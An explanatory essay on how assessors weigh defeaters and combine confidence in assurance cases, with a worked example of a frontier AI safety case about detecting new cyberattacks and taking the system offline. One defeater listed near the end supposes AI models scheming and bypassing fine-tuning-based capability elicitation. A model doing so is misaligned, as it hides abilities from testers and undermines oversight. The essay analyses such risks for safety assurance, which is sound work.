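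Their example comes from a safety case about cyberattacks. The developers claim that they would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take their AI system offline within seven days. One defeater is that new types of attack without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the system running might ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues use invented inputs and set all the weights to 1:

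| | Slow detection | Ignored shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore investigate slow detection first. This seems reasonable, but the formula can rank objections badly because it adds probability and impact. With an effort of 0.6, an objection that was 90% likely to be true but had no effect on the top claim would score 1.5, ahead of both real problems. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to test how the weights affect the result. Multiplying probability by impact would be simpler, and a harmless objection would then always score zero. Impact should then mean the damage a defeater would do if it were true, since the probability is the chance that it is true.

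They also warn that defeaters can depend on one another. For example, one test might settle two of them, or fixing one might make another irrelevant.

The order in which defeaters are examined does not change which ones need an answer. But finding a fatal problem early can save months of work and, if the system is already in use, shorten the time that people are at risk.

### When to stop looking

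Under Bloomfield and Rushby's indefeasibility criterion, developers can stop searching for doubts once they are confident that no credible new one would change the decision. The idea comes from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she seems to be right only by luck. Learning that the clock had stopped would take away her reason. Likewise, an assurance case might correctly conclude that a program has no unreachable code, but only by luck, because the engineers tested the wrong release.

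Indefeasibility is a good goal, but it is hard to use as a stopping rule because nobody can list the objections that nobody has thought of. Rushby recognizes this, and says that in practice indefeasibility means being unable to imagine any new information that would change the verdict. But an unimaginative team will reach that point sooner than an imaginative one. Goodenough and colleagues say that people will never identify every defeater, and settle for as many as is "reasonable and practicable". That standard is more modest, but it does not tell a team when to stop either.

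Rushby responds to the worries that considering every possible defeater would cost too much and that reviewers could hold up a project with endless far-fetched objections. He argues that if a case is indefeasible, the developers can dismiss most new objections quickly, for reasons already on record. This is plausible for a finished case, but it does not help the developers find out whether theirs is finished.

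A team can sometimes estimate how many defeaters it has missed by comparing independent searches. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real defeaters and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of all the defeaters, or about 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when some defeaters are hard for everyone to see, as the most surprising ones usually are. A small overlap is still a clear sign that it is too early to stop searching.

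An assessor who calls a case indefeasible should therefore also report who searched, for how long, and how recently they found anything serious.

### The doubts that remain

Developers cannot remove every doubt. For example, a control system may be able to survive two faults on one mission, which past experience suggests is enough, but a third fault is still possible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept this as a residual doubt if they have considered how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do. The assessor then ignores it when judging whether the argument is sound. If the developers have underestimated the risk, the case can look sound even though the system is dangerous.

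Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts into four classes, by comparing their risk with a threshold for concern. The examples here are warnings from a static analysis tool:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The risk from this one doubt is above the threshold | An unexplained warning about code that controls the brakes |
| Minor | The risk from this one doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it | A possible fault that the tool could not rule out and a person judged harmless |
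| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose combined risk is below the threshold | Ten such possible faults |
| Negligible | The combined risk is below the threshold even if there are many | Warnings about programming style |

Developers must eliminate a significant doubt or reduce the risk it poses. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in the final assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that developers must investigate any suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong, because the consequences could be serious.

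The distinction between minor and manageable matters because small risks add up. Bloomfield and Rushby say that 10 items that depend on human review might be acceptable, but not 100. Suppose each item has a one in 1,000 chance of being a real fault that the reviewer wrongly dismissed. The chance of at least one such fault is about 1% with 10 items and about 9.5% with 100. If the threshold were 2%, the developers could accept 10 items, but if they had 100 they would have to reduce the number, perhaps with a better analysis tool that leaves fewer for people to review.

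Estimating the one in 1,000 is the difficult part. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how reliably people do this kind of review, and otherwise leave both the risks and the threshold to expert judgment. Such judgment can fail badly, as it did when the Nimrod's fire hazard was rated "Tolerable".

Expert judgment is even harder to rely on when the danger is new. In the cyberattack example, the developers plan to watch for new types of attack because they can't test an AI system for attacks that nobody has imagined. If they doubt that their monitoring would work in time, they have to assess the risk from the attacks it would miss. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developers can't do this convincingly without knowing what those attacks are, and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. The developers would then have to argue that people could withstand an unforeseen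 attack and recover from it, and provide evidence for that claim.

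## Calculating confidence in the top claim

By this stage the assessor has checked the reasoning, accepted the evidence and dealt with the defeaters. The case is sound, but some of its subclaims passed their thresholds by a wider margin than others. The assessor can estimate confidence in the whole case by giving each of the lowest claims a probability and combining these step by step up to the top claim.

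The assessor could express confidence in words instead of numbers, but people interpret words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but they can look more precise than they are, as they did before the Challenger accident. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report gives a separate rule for each way that subclaims can support a claim.

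### Probabilities inside a claim and about a claim

The claim "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand" contains what Bloomfield and Rushby call an internal probability. The developers have to support it with evidence about failure rates, such as the results of random tests, and in the argument they cite a theory of reliability for the arithmetic.

An external probability is the assessor's confidence in a claim, which is a judgement about the argument rather than part of it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares it to the track record of a weather forecaster. If it has rained on one in 20 of the days the forecaster said would be sunny, people can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun. They could have the same kind of confidence in a forecast that was itself a probability.

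One case can use both internal and external probabilities. For example, the developers could treat sensor failures inside the argument, while the assessor estimates from outside how likely the evidence is to be misleading. A claim can also include its own confidence, as in "95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", in which case an external probability would be redundant.

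Developers can also trade the probability stated inside a claim against the external probability, which is the confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated amount has at most a stated probability. The second claim is weaker, so the same evidence can justify more confidence in it. When a decision depends on an explicit failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting the rate inside the claim. The rules for combining confidence apply to external probabilities.

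### Starting at the bottom

The assessor first estimates P(C|E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, for each claim that rests directly on evidence. Experts estimate the probability that each assumption is true, perhaps from historical data. For a residual doubt, the assessor can enter a probability that it will have no effect, or leave it out.

The simplest step has one subclaim and one sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each, and allow a further factor for any weakness in the inference. With 80% for the subclaim, 90% for the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95, confidence in the claim above is

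0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68.4%

If the step is deductive, the factor should be 1, which would give 72%.

This figure is the probability that the argument works. The claim may be true even if the argument doesn't work, so the figure is a lower limit on the probability that the claim is true. For example, a program can be free of unreachable code even if its engineers measured the coverage badly.

### When the claim needs every subclaim

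If a claim follows from two subclaims together, and the assessor is 95% confident in one and 90% confident in the other, then confidence in the claim is at least 85%. Out of 1,000 situations that fit everything the assessor knows, the first subclaim is false in 50 and the second in 100, so at most 150 contain a false subclaim. Both subclaims are true in the remaining situations, of which there are at least 850, so the claim is true in those too.

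This is the **sum of doubts** rule:

doubt in the claim ≤ d1 + d2 + ... + dn

Here d1 to dn are the doubts in the subclaims. A sideclaim counts as one more premise. In terms of the confidences c1 to cn, the rule is that confidence in the claim is at least c1 + c2 + ... + cn − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. This is the Fréchet lower bound.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved the rule in 1966, and Ernest Adams later built a theory of uncertain reasoning around it. The rule holds for any deductive argument, however the premises are related. No stricter limit holds in general, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some set of probabilities makes the doubt in the conclusion equal to the sum of the doubts in the premises.

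In the example, that would happen if the two subclaims were never false together and the claim was false whenever either of them was. (Barrett and colleagues write that independent doubts add up exactly, but doubts do so only if they are mutually exclusive.) If the subclaims are independent, both are false in 5 of the 1,000 situations, so at least one is false in only 145. The chance that both are true is then 85.5%, the product of 95% and 90%.

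Subclaims often depend on one another. A team that did one task carefully probably did the next one carefully too. The **conditional chain** allows for this:

confidence in the claim = c1 × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

This product of conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that all three subclaims are true. It suits subclaims that build on each other in sequence, and it reduces to the plain product when they are independent. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the plain product is usually justified anyway, because an assessor of a sound case judges each subclaim on the assumption that the rest of the case is true, so the numbers would already be conditional. They accepted that some readers would find this too bold and offered the sum of doubts as the cautious alternative.

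However the subclaims depend on each other, the probability that all of them are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. In the example, this probability is between 85% and 90%.

Adams also found a tighter limit on the doubt for arguments that do not need all their premises. An unnecessary premise adds nothing to this limit, and if either of two premises would be enough, each adds only half of its doubt. If either testing or static analysis alone could establish that a program has no unreachable code, the limit would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

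### Why Bloomfield and Rushby dropped their earlier rules

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended the product for deductive steps with independent subclaims, and the sum of doubts as a conservative fallback. *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA* (Rushby, 2022) presented the sum of doubts as the main numerical measure in a software tool for assurance cases. The tool coloured each part of the argument according to its doubt. Rushby said the numbers were for comparing arguments and finding their weak parts, and that nobody should base an overall decision on them. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their 2024 paper saying they no longer recommended either rule for general use.

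Multiplying the confidence in each claim, or subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100%, can give very low confidence in a large case. If a case rests on 200 bottom-level claims, each with 99% confidence, the product is 13% and the sum of doubts gives zero. Even with 99.9% confidence in each claim, the results are only 82% and 80%.

The rules also leave most of the argument unused. The confidence in the top claim is the product of all the numbers at the bottom, however the developers arrange the steps. Worse, deleting part of the argument increases the result. If the developers of the aircraft program removed the static analysis, the product would rise from 85.5% to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that such a deletion usually leaves a step that is no longer deductive, so the argument would fail the check for soundness. That deals with deletions, but the result still falls when developers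 add a second method to make a claim more certain.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to a difference between logic and probability. In logic, all the subclaims of a step are treated alike, and each must be true. But developers include subclaims for different reasons. Some cover different circumstances, while others cover the same circumstances in different ways, in which case confidence should rise from the subclaims to the claim they support. In the new method, the rule for calculating confidence depends on why the subclaims were included. The two older rules are kept for steps that fit them and as a warning sign, since a single weak subclaim strongly affects the result of either.

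The arithmetic behind the low results was correct. If an argument needs 200 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the argument probably contains a false claim. The top claim may still be true, so a lower limit of 13% on its probability is correct but of little use to a decision-maker.

### Two methods for the same claim

The unreachable-code case uses testing and static analysis to support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby think of each method as ruling out some of the situations in which the claim would be false. Suppose testing rules out 95% of these situations and static analysis rules out 90%. If the methods miss things independently, static analysis also rules out 90% of what testing left. The doubt that remains is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. This is the **product of doubts**:

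doubt in the claim = d1 × d2 × ... × dn

Adding the two shares and subtracting the overlap, which would otherwise count twice, gives the same answer: 95% + 90% − 85.5% = 99.5%. The logical assessment still requires both subclaims to be true, but this calculation counts a situation as ruled out if either method deals with it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge how far this departs from the usual way of combining logic with probability.

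The result depends heavily on independence. If static analysis ruled out only situations that testing had already ruled out, confidence would stay at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment, and their rule for it is to take the maximum of the confidences. They see little use for containment itself, but the maximum is a cautious choice when nobody can justify independence. The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is weak. With two subclaims at 49%, the product of doubts gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% if the subclaims overlap completely to 98% if they don't overlap at all.

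The step also has a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose the assessor is 90% confident in it and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the static analysis seems to have reduced confidence in the program.

This happens because the multiplication gives the argument no credit at all if the sideclaim is false. If the only thing wrong is that the methods are not independent, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. The calculation should then be

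0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

The lower figure would be reasonable if the sideclaim also covered something both methods rely on, such as a complete list of the files in the release. An error there could undermine both. Splitting the sideclaim in two would help, because a doubt about independence would then remove only the benefit of the second method.

A less visible problem is that P(C|E) includes the assessor's starting confidence, which the rule can count twice. If an assessor was already 90% confident in the program and the static analysis report left that unchanged, the rule would still cut the doubt after testing from 5% to 0.5%. A confirmation measure should show that the report added nothing, but it would not remove milder double counting. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident at the start, and that testing alone would raise this to 95% and static analysis alone to 90%. If the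 two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7% confidence for both together. This leaves 2.3% doubt, whereas multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%.

The rule works better if the 95% means that testing would expose the unreachable code in 95% of the programs that have it. Two independent methods would then both miss it in 0.5% of such programs, and the assessor could use that figure to update the starting confidence.

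### Different subclaims for different hazards

Developers often divide a claim by hazard, component or operating condition, so that each subclaim covers its own part of the problem. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a system faces two hazards. The argument needs three parts, because the hazards may also occur together:

| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|
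| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% |
| Everything else | 10% | 80% |

The rule for such partitions is a **weighted average**, with the shares of the risk as weights:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

Multiplying by 99% for the sideclaim, that the parts are separate and complete, gives 89.6%.

This cannot be right if the claim is that the system is safe against all the hazards. That claim is true only if all three subclaims are true, and the subclaim about everything else has a probability of only 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the same principle in their 2024 paper, where they point out that a combination of claims can't be more probable than any one of its parts. They illustrate this with a psychology experiment in which people are told about Linda, a former student activist, and most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than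 to be a bank teller. Subtracting the sum of the three subclaims' doubts from 100% gives 65%, and multiplying their probabilities gives 68.4%, so confidence in the whole claim should be between 65% and 80%.

The weighted average applies to a claim about a single event. Suppose the claim is that the system will deal safely with the next hazardous event, and that the shares in the table are the chances of each kind of event. Only one part of the table will then apply, although nobody knows which, and the chance of a safe outcome is at least 90.5%. Over the life of a fleet of aircraft, however, every kind of event may occur, so the claim that "the aircraft is safe" has to cover all of them.

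The average can also describe how much of the original doubt the argument has removed. Suppose an assessor began with 20% doubt about the system, divided among the three parts in the proportions shown. If the argument removed 90% of the doubt about hazard 1, 95% about hazard 2 and 80% about everything else, it would remove 90.5% of the total and leave 1.9% doubt about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's derivation of the rule is similar because they measure confidence within each part relative to that part. On this reading, the percentages are shares of doubt removed, not probabilities that the subclaims are true. An assessor who enters ordinary probabilities will get too high an answer for any claim that covers every hazard.

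### Seven answers from the same three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step whose three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The table puts their results in order, with one correction:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it is meant to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All are needed, and their dependence is unknown |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All are needed and independent |
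| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All are needed and build on each other |
| Simple average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | Each covers an equal part of the problem |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 | Each covers a part of a different size |
| Maximum | Largest of the three | 0.9 | One rules out everything that the others do |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Each supports the same claim independently |

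The conditional chain uses two extra figures that Bloomfield and Rushby supply: the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and in the third if the first two are. They give the weighted average as 0.865, but the sum they print comes to 0.86. They probably swapped 0.85 and 0.8, since switching them back gives 0.865.

The chance that all three subclaims are true cannot be above 0.8, so the last four rules must be calculating something else. The choice of rule affects the result much more than better evidence does. Doubt in the claim is 45% under the sum of doubts and 0.3% under the product of doubts, which is 150 times smaller. If the developers raised all three confidences to 0.95, the product of the confidences would rise only from 0.612 to 0.857.

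A developer who wants a high figure has a reason to describe subclaims as diverse. The assessor should ask the developer to justify the rule used at each step, and should repeat the calculation with the most plausible alternative. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such "what if" exercises when nobody knows how the subclaims are related. For more complicated dependencies they suggest a Bayesian network, but they prefer a tested theory of the particular combination. For unreachable code, that might be a theory of which faults a given kind of testing finds and which of the remaining faults static analysis finds.

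### Taking an AI system offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to the claim in their cyberattack example that the developers would detect a new type of attack and take their AI system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims, and each of these rests on one item of evidence and one sideclaim:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
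| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developers revise the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The system goes offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

These inputs are invented for illustration. Multiplying the three products gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues also multiply by 80% for the sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay, which reduces the result to 17%. The sum-of-doubts method gives a negative confidence, which they round up to zero.

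Bloomfield and Rushby later used this example to illustrate the conditional chain. The subclaim about revision assumes that someone has detected the attack, and the one about removal assumes that the earlier activities have succeeded. The percentages are therefore conditional, and Bloomfield and Rushby call their product exact. It is the exact probability that the developers meet all three time limits. However, the claim is about the total of seven days, and the developers could still meet that limit if detection took two days and revision took three. Barrett and colleagues note that a quicker revision would leave more time for the shutdown. The chance of meeting the overall limit could therefore be higher than 21.8%.

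Barrett and colleagues then ask how good the inputs would have to be for 95% confidence in the claim. This part of the case has seven components: three items of evidence, their three sideclaims and the sideclaim about delay. If all seven are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3%, whichever of the two rules the assessor uses:

- **Product:** 0.9927 multiplied by itself seven times is 0.95.
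- **Sum of doubts:** 5% of doubt divided among seven components is 0.71% each, or 99.29% confidence.

If one component had a confidence of 95%, the other six would have to be certain. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

These figures assume that the claim needs every component. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse evidence might make the target easier to reach. For example, the developers could monitor chat groups on the dark web and also receive reports from other companies' security centres. If each source independently caught 90% of new types of attack, together they would catch 99%, a large improvement but still just short of 99.3%. Attackers who work hard to stay hidden may also escape both sources.

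### Asking language models for the probabilities

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument, and different people may give very different estimates. The Delphi method is a common way to combine expert opinions. Experts make their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with copies of a language model so that other people could inspect and repeat the procedure. They used it to estimate how likely various defeaters were to be true, and suggest also using it for P(C|E). They did not use it for the percentages in the seven-day example.

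The panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is now far behind the best ones. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and the procedure went like this:

1. Each copy reads a description of the question and gives a probability.
2. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops.
3. Otherwise every copy receives a summary of the answers and tries again, for up to five rounds.
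4. The final estimate is a weighted average, in which copies whose answers changed less between rounds count for more.

Barrett and colleagues set the model to give unusually varied answers, because a Delphi panel is supposed to contain different points of view. The weights favour copies of the model that forecast consistently, but a copy can also be consistent because it fails to revise its forecasts when given good reasons to.

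They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, later than the model's October 2023 knowledge cutoff, and had since been settled. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often events happened, even though the human forecasts dated from just before each question closed, when people sometimes had over six months of extra information.

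A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, though. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, someone who answered "40%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in judging which events were more likely. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the people on Metaculus. Its copies also tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong, which could be a useful warning, but the statistical evidence for this tendency was borderline (p = 0.053).

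Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyberattack safety case. The panel gave a probability of 19% to the defeater that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning (extra training, which the testers use to bring out hidden abilities). It gave each of the other seven between 62% and 73%, although they covered very different worries, such as that developers have reasons not to shut a system down and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. Either these seven are about equally likely, or the panel could hardly distinguish how likely each one was.

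Over ten repeats, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points, so the procedure is fairly reproducible, which is an advantage over a single expert. But the copies share the same training, so they can all make the same mistake, and repeating the procedure would not reveal it. Estimates this rough may be good enough to decide which objection to investigate first. They cannot show that a component has reached 99.3% rather than 95%, and in the seven-day example that difference would reduce confidence in the claim from 95% to about 70%.

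## Other ways of grading confidence and the tests they failed

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose two assessors, Ann and Ben, each give a probability of 50% that a program contains no unreachable code. Ann has seen no evidence, while Ben has two good reports that contradict each other. Ann needs to collect evidence, but Ben needs to find out which report is wrong.

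Some researchers therefore grade confidence with several numbers at once, or with words. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives a common justification, that probability theory does not distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. This is not quite right. A subjective probability can describe a lack of knowledge, as Ann's does, but nobody can tell her 50% from Ben's from the number alone.

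In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence, most of which are designed to record more than a single probability. They found that nine could give implausible results.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster developed this theory in 1967 and Shafer extended it in 1976. It lets people assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a noisy sensor that observes a red, yellow or green signal light. Suppose the sensor's readings justify these "masses", which must add up to 1:

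- red: 0.5
- yellow: 0.1
- either red or yellow: 0.3
- any of the three colours: 0.1

The belief in red is 0.5, because only that much of the mass definitely supports red. The plausibility of red is 1 minus the belief that the light is some other colour. Only the 0.1 for yellow definitely counts against red, so red's plausibility is 0.9. The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 represents what the observer does not know.

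A claim is either true or false, so an assessor needs only three masses: belief, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the remainder assigned to neither. Ann would enter 0 for belief, 0 for disbelief and 1 for uncertainty.

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Ayoub and colleagues (2013) apply it to a claim that the probability of a hazard is below one in a million. Their evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, and a set of test results:

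| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The rule multiplies every mass for the analysis by every mass for the testing, then sorts the nine products:

- For the claim (both sources support it, or one does and the other is uncertain): 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66
- Against the claim: 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.09
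- Uncertain: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- Contradictory (one source is for and the other against): 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19

It discards the contradictory 0.19 and divides the other totals by the remaining 0.81, which gives the last row of the table.

When sources disagree strongly, discarding contradictions can lower the uncertainty even though Ben has no idea which report to trust. Suppose one of his reports gives 0.95 belief, the other gives 0.95 disbelief, and each leaves 0.05 uncertain. The rule discards 90% of the mass and ends with 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.03 uncertainty. In this theory, uncertainty means a shortage of evidence, so disagreement shows up only as high belief alongside high disbelief. That is still more informative than a single figure of 50%. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of rules as a sign that nobody has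 settled the details.

### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic also describes an opinion by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which together mark a point in a triangle. It adds a way to translate an opinion into an amount of evidence. In an early version, dividing the belief and the disbelief by the uncertainty gives the equivalent number of favourable and unfavourable observations:

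| Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 77 | 22 |

Both opinions favour the claim in the same proportion, but the lower one represents 11 times as much evidence. Each corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of an unknown frequency that narrows as observations accumulate. This suits a claim about how often a shutdown system works, but it is harder to interpret for the claim that a program has no unreachable code, because that claim does not involve a frequency.

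The translation is also partly a convention. Jøsang's later formulas double the number of observations, so the upper opinion would represent 14 favourable and 4 unfavourable observations. Duan and colleagues (2015), who applied the logic to assurance cases, told Graydon and Holloway that they had used the older formulas because they found them first. An expert who chooses the three numbers by judgement would not know how much evidence the numbers represent without knowing which formulas the analyst will use.

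### Networks copied from the argument

Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995), in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, proposed Bayesian networks as an aid for building and criticising safety cases. People have to design these networks by hand. Denney, Pai and Habli (2011) instead base the network on the structure of the assurance argument.

In their method, experts grade each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from "very low" (0–20%) to "very high" (80–100%) confidence. They enter each grade as a bell-shaped curve rather than a single value, and a wide curve shows that they are unsure of the grade. The curve for each higher node is centred on a weighted average of the nodes that support it.

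Bloomfield and Rushby object that a Bayesian network copied from an assurance argument lacks the most useful information. In their testing example, a wrong specification makes both the program and the expected test results more likely to be wrong. A network's designer can include both dependencies, but an assurance argument does not contain them. They conclude that Denney, Pai and Habli take on the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main benefit.

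### Scales in words

Cyra and Górski ask assessors to decide whether a claim is "rejectable", "opposable", "tolerable" or "acceptable", and to grade their confidence in that decision. The six confidence grades are "lack of confidence", "very low", "low", "high", "very high" and "for sure". Combining the two judgements gives a 24-point scale, on which an assessor might call a claim "with high confidence tolerable".

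The method converts the words into Dempster-Shafer masses. "Tolerable" stands for 2/3 and "high confidence" for 3/5, so the belief is 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4 and the disbelief is 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2, which leaves 0.4 uncertain. (The full method first adjusts these values with curves fitted to people's judgements.)

The curves came from an experiment with 31 master's students, who each judged five simple arguments. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 of a grade. The method's answers differed from theirs by between 0.66 and 1.10, so it matched the students about as well as they matched their own earlier answers. However, Graydon and Holloway point out that Cyra and Górski used the same data to fit the curves and to test them. The students may also have judged the arguments wrongly.

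*Certus* has a simpler scale of nine levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, so a degree of belief can belong partly to one level and partly to the next. The user writes the rule for each step, such as "take the lowest level among the subclaims". A reviewer can read that rule and disagree with it, which is much harder with a table of weights.

### How the NASA study worked

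Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, published a journal version of their study in 2017. Of the 12 methods they studied, five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. The papers on these methods typically applied a method to one example and showed that the answer was plausible. Graydon and Holloway thought this was weak evidence, since a method can work on one example and fail on the next.

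Graydon and Holloway first reproduced each paper's example, then changed some of the facts and ran the calculation again. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that proponents could not easily accuse them of misusing the method. Diemert and colleagues write that the attempts to reproduce the examples had minimal success. However, Graydon and Holloway list ten of the 12 as reproduced, though they had to guess some missing inputs. They found counterexamples for nine of those ten and did not understand the tenth well enough to vary it.

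### One bad hazard among many

Ayoub and colleagues' example has two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21, with formal proofs that the developers have eliminated 20 of them. In one version, an engineer had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one of those 20 hazards, which made that proof worthless. In another, the proofs were fine but operating experience showed that the remaining hazard was occurring far too often.

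| Version | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One worthless proof | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| One hazard occurring too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Belief in the claim about the worthless proof fell from 0.8 to 0.05. The method averages the hazards with equal weights, so belief that the developers had dealt with all the hazards fell by only 0.036. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument if its uncertainty is very high relative to its belief, and all three versions pass that test. Recording disbelief separately did not help, because the method averaged disbelief too.

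The same thing happened with Denney, Pai and Habli's network, which concerns an aircraft's pitot probe, a tube for measuring airspeed. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the probe was failing more often than the safety argument allowed, confidence in the top claim dropped only from mostly "high" to mostly "medium". In their reconstruction, the probe's reliability counts for a quarter of the average, so even the worst possible result moves the average by about one grade.

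Duan and colleagues' example is an airport X-ray machine that must not give people too much radiation. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a strong proof supported the software but the software failed a test. Belief and disbelief in the software claim were then both 49%, yet belief in the top claim was 90%, largely because Duan and colleagues combined the software claim with a claim about a timer interlock as if either would be enough. If the top claim needs both, multiplying the two beliefs gives about 40%. Adding a mediocre code inspection raised belief in the software claim to 51%, although an inspection might be unable to find the fault that made the test fail, such as a wrong compiler setting.

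Cyra and Górski's method can fail in the opposite direction. In one variant, the assessor was sure that the developers had dealt with four of 20 hazards, had very high confidence about 13, and had high confidence about the other three. The method gave very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same result when the assessor was sure about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the other one.

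Whether the low confidence is implausible, as Graydon and Holloway say, depends on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very high" meant an 80% probability and "high" meant 60%, and the hazards were independent, the chance that the developers had dealt with all 20 would be only about 1%. The more convincing complaint is that the two situations get the same grade, even though one needs better evidence throughout the case and the other needs work on a single hazard.

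### Splitting one hazard into many

Developers have some freedom in how they count hazards. They might list ten dangerous states separately or describe them all as one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the effect on an average with two subclaims, one at 95% and the other at 50%:

- two subclaims: (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5%
- the stronger one split into ten, each at 95%: (10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

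Graydon and Holloway found three methods whose results can change even when nothing about the system or its evidence has changed. One of them, Yamamoto's, averages scores from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). With nine hazards at 2 and one at −1, the average was 1.7. When Graydon and Holloway merged the nine hazards into one, the average fell to 0.5.

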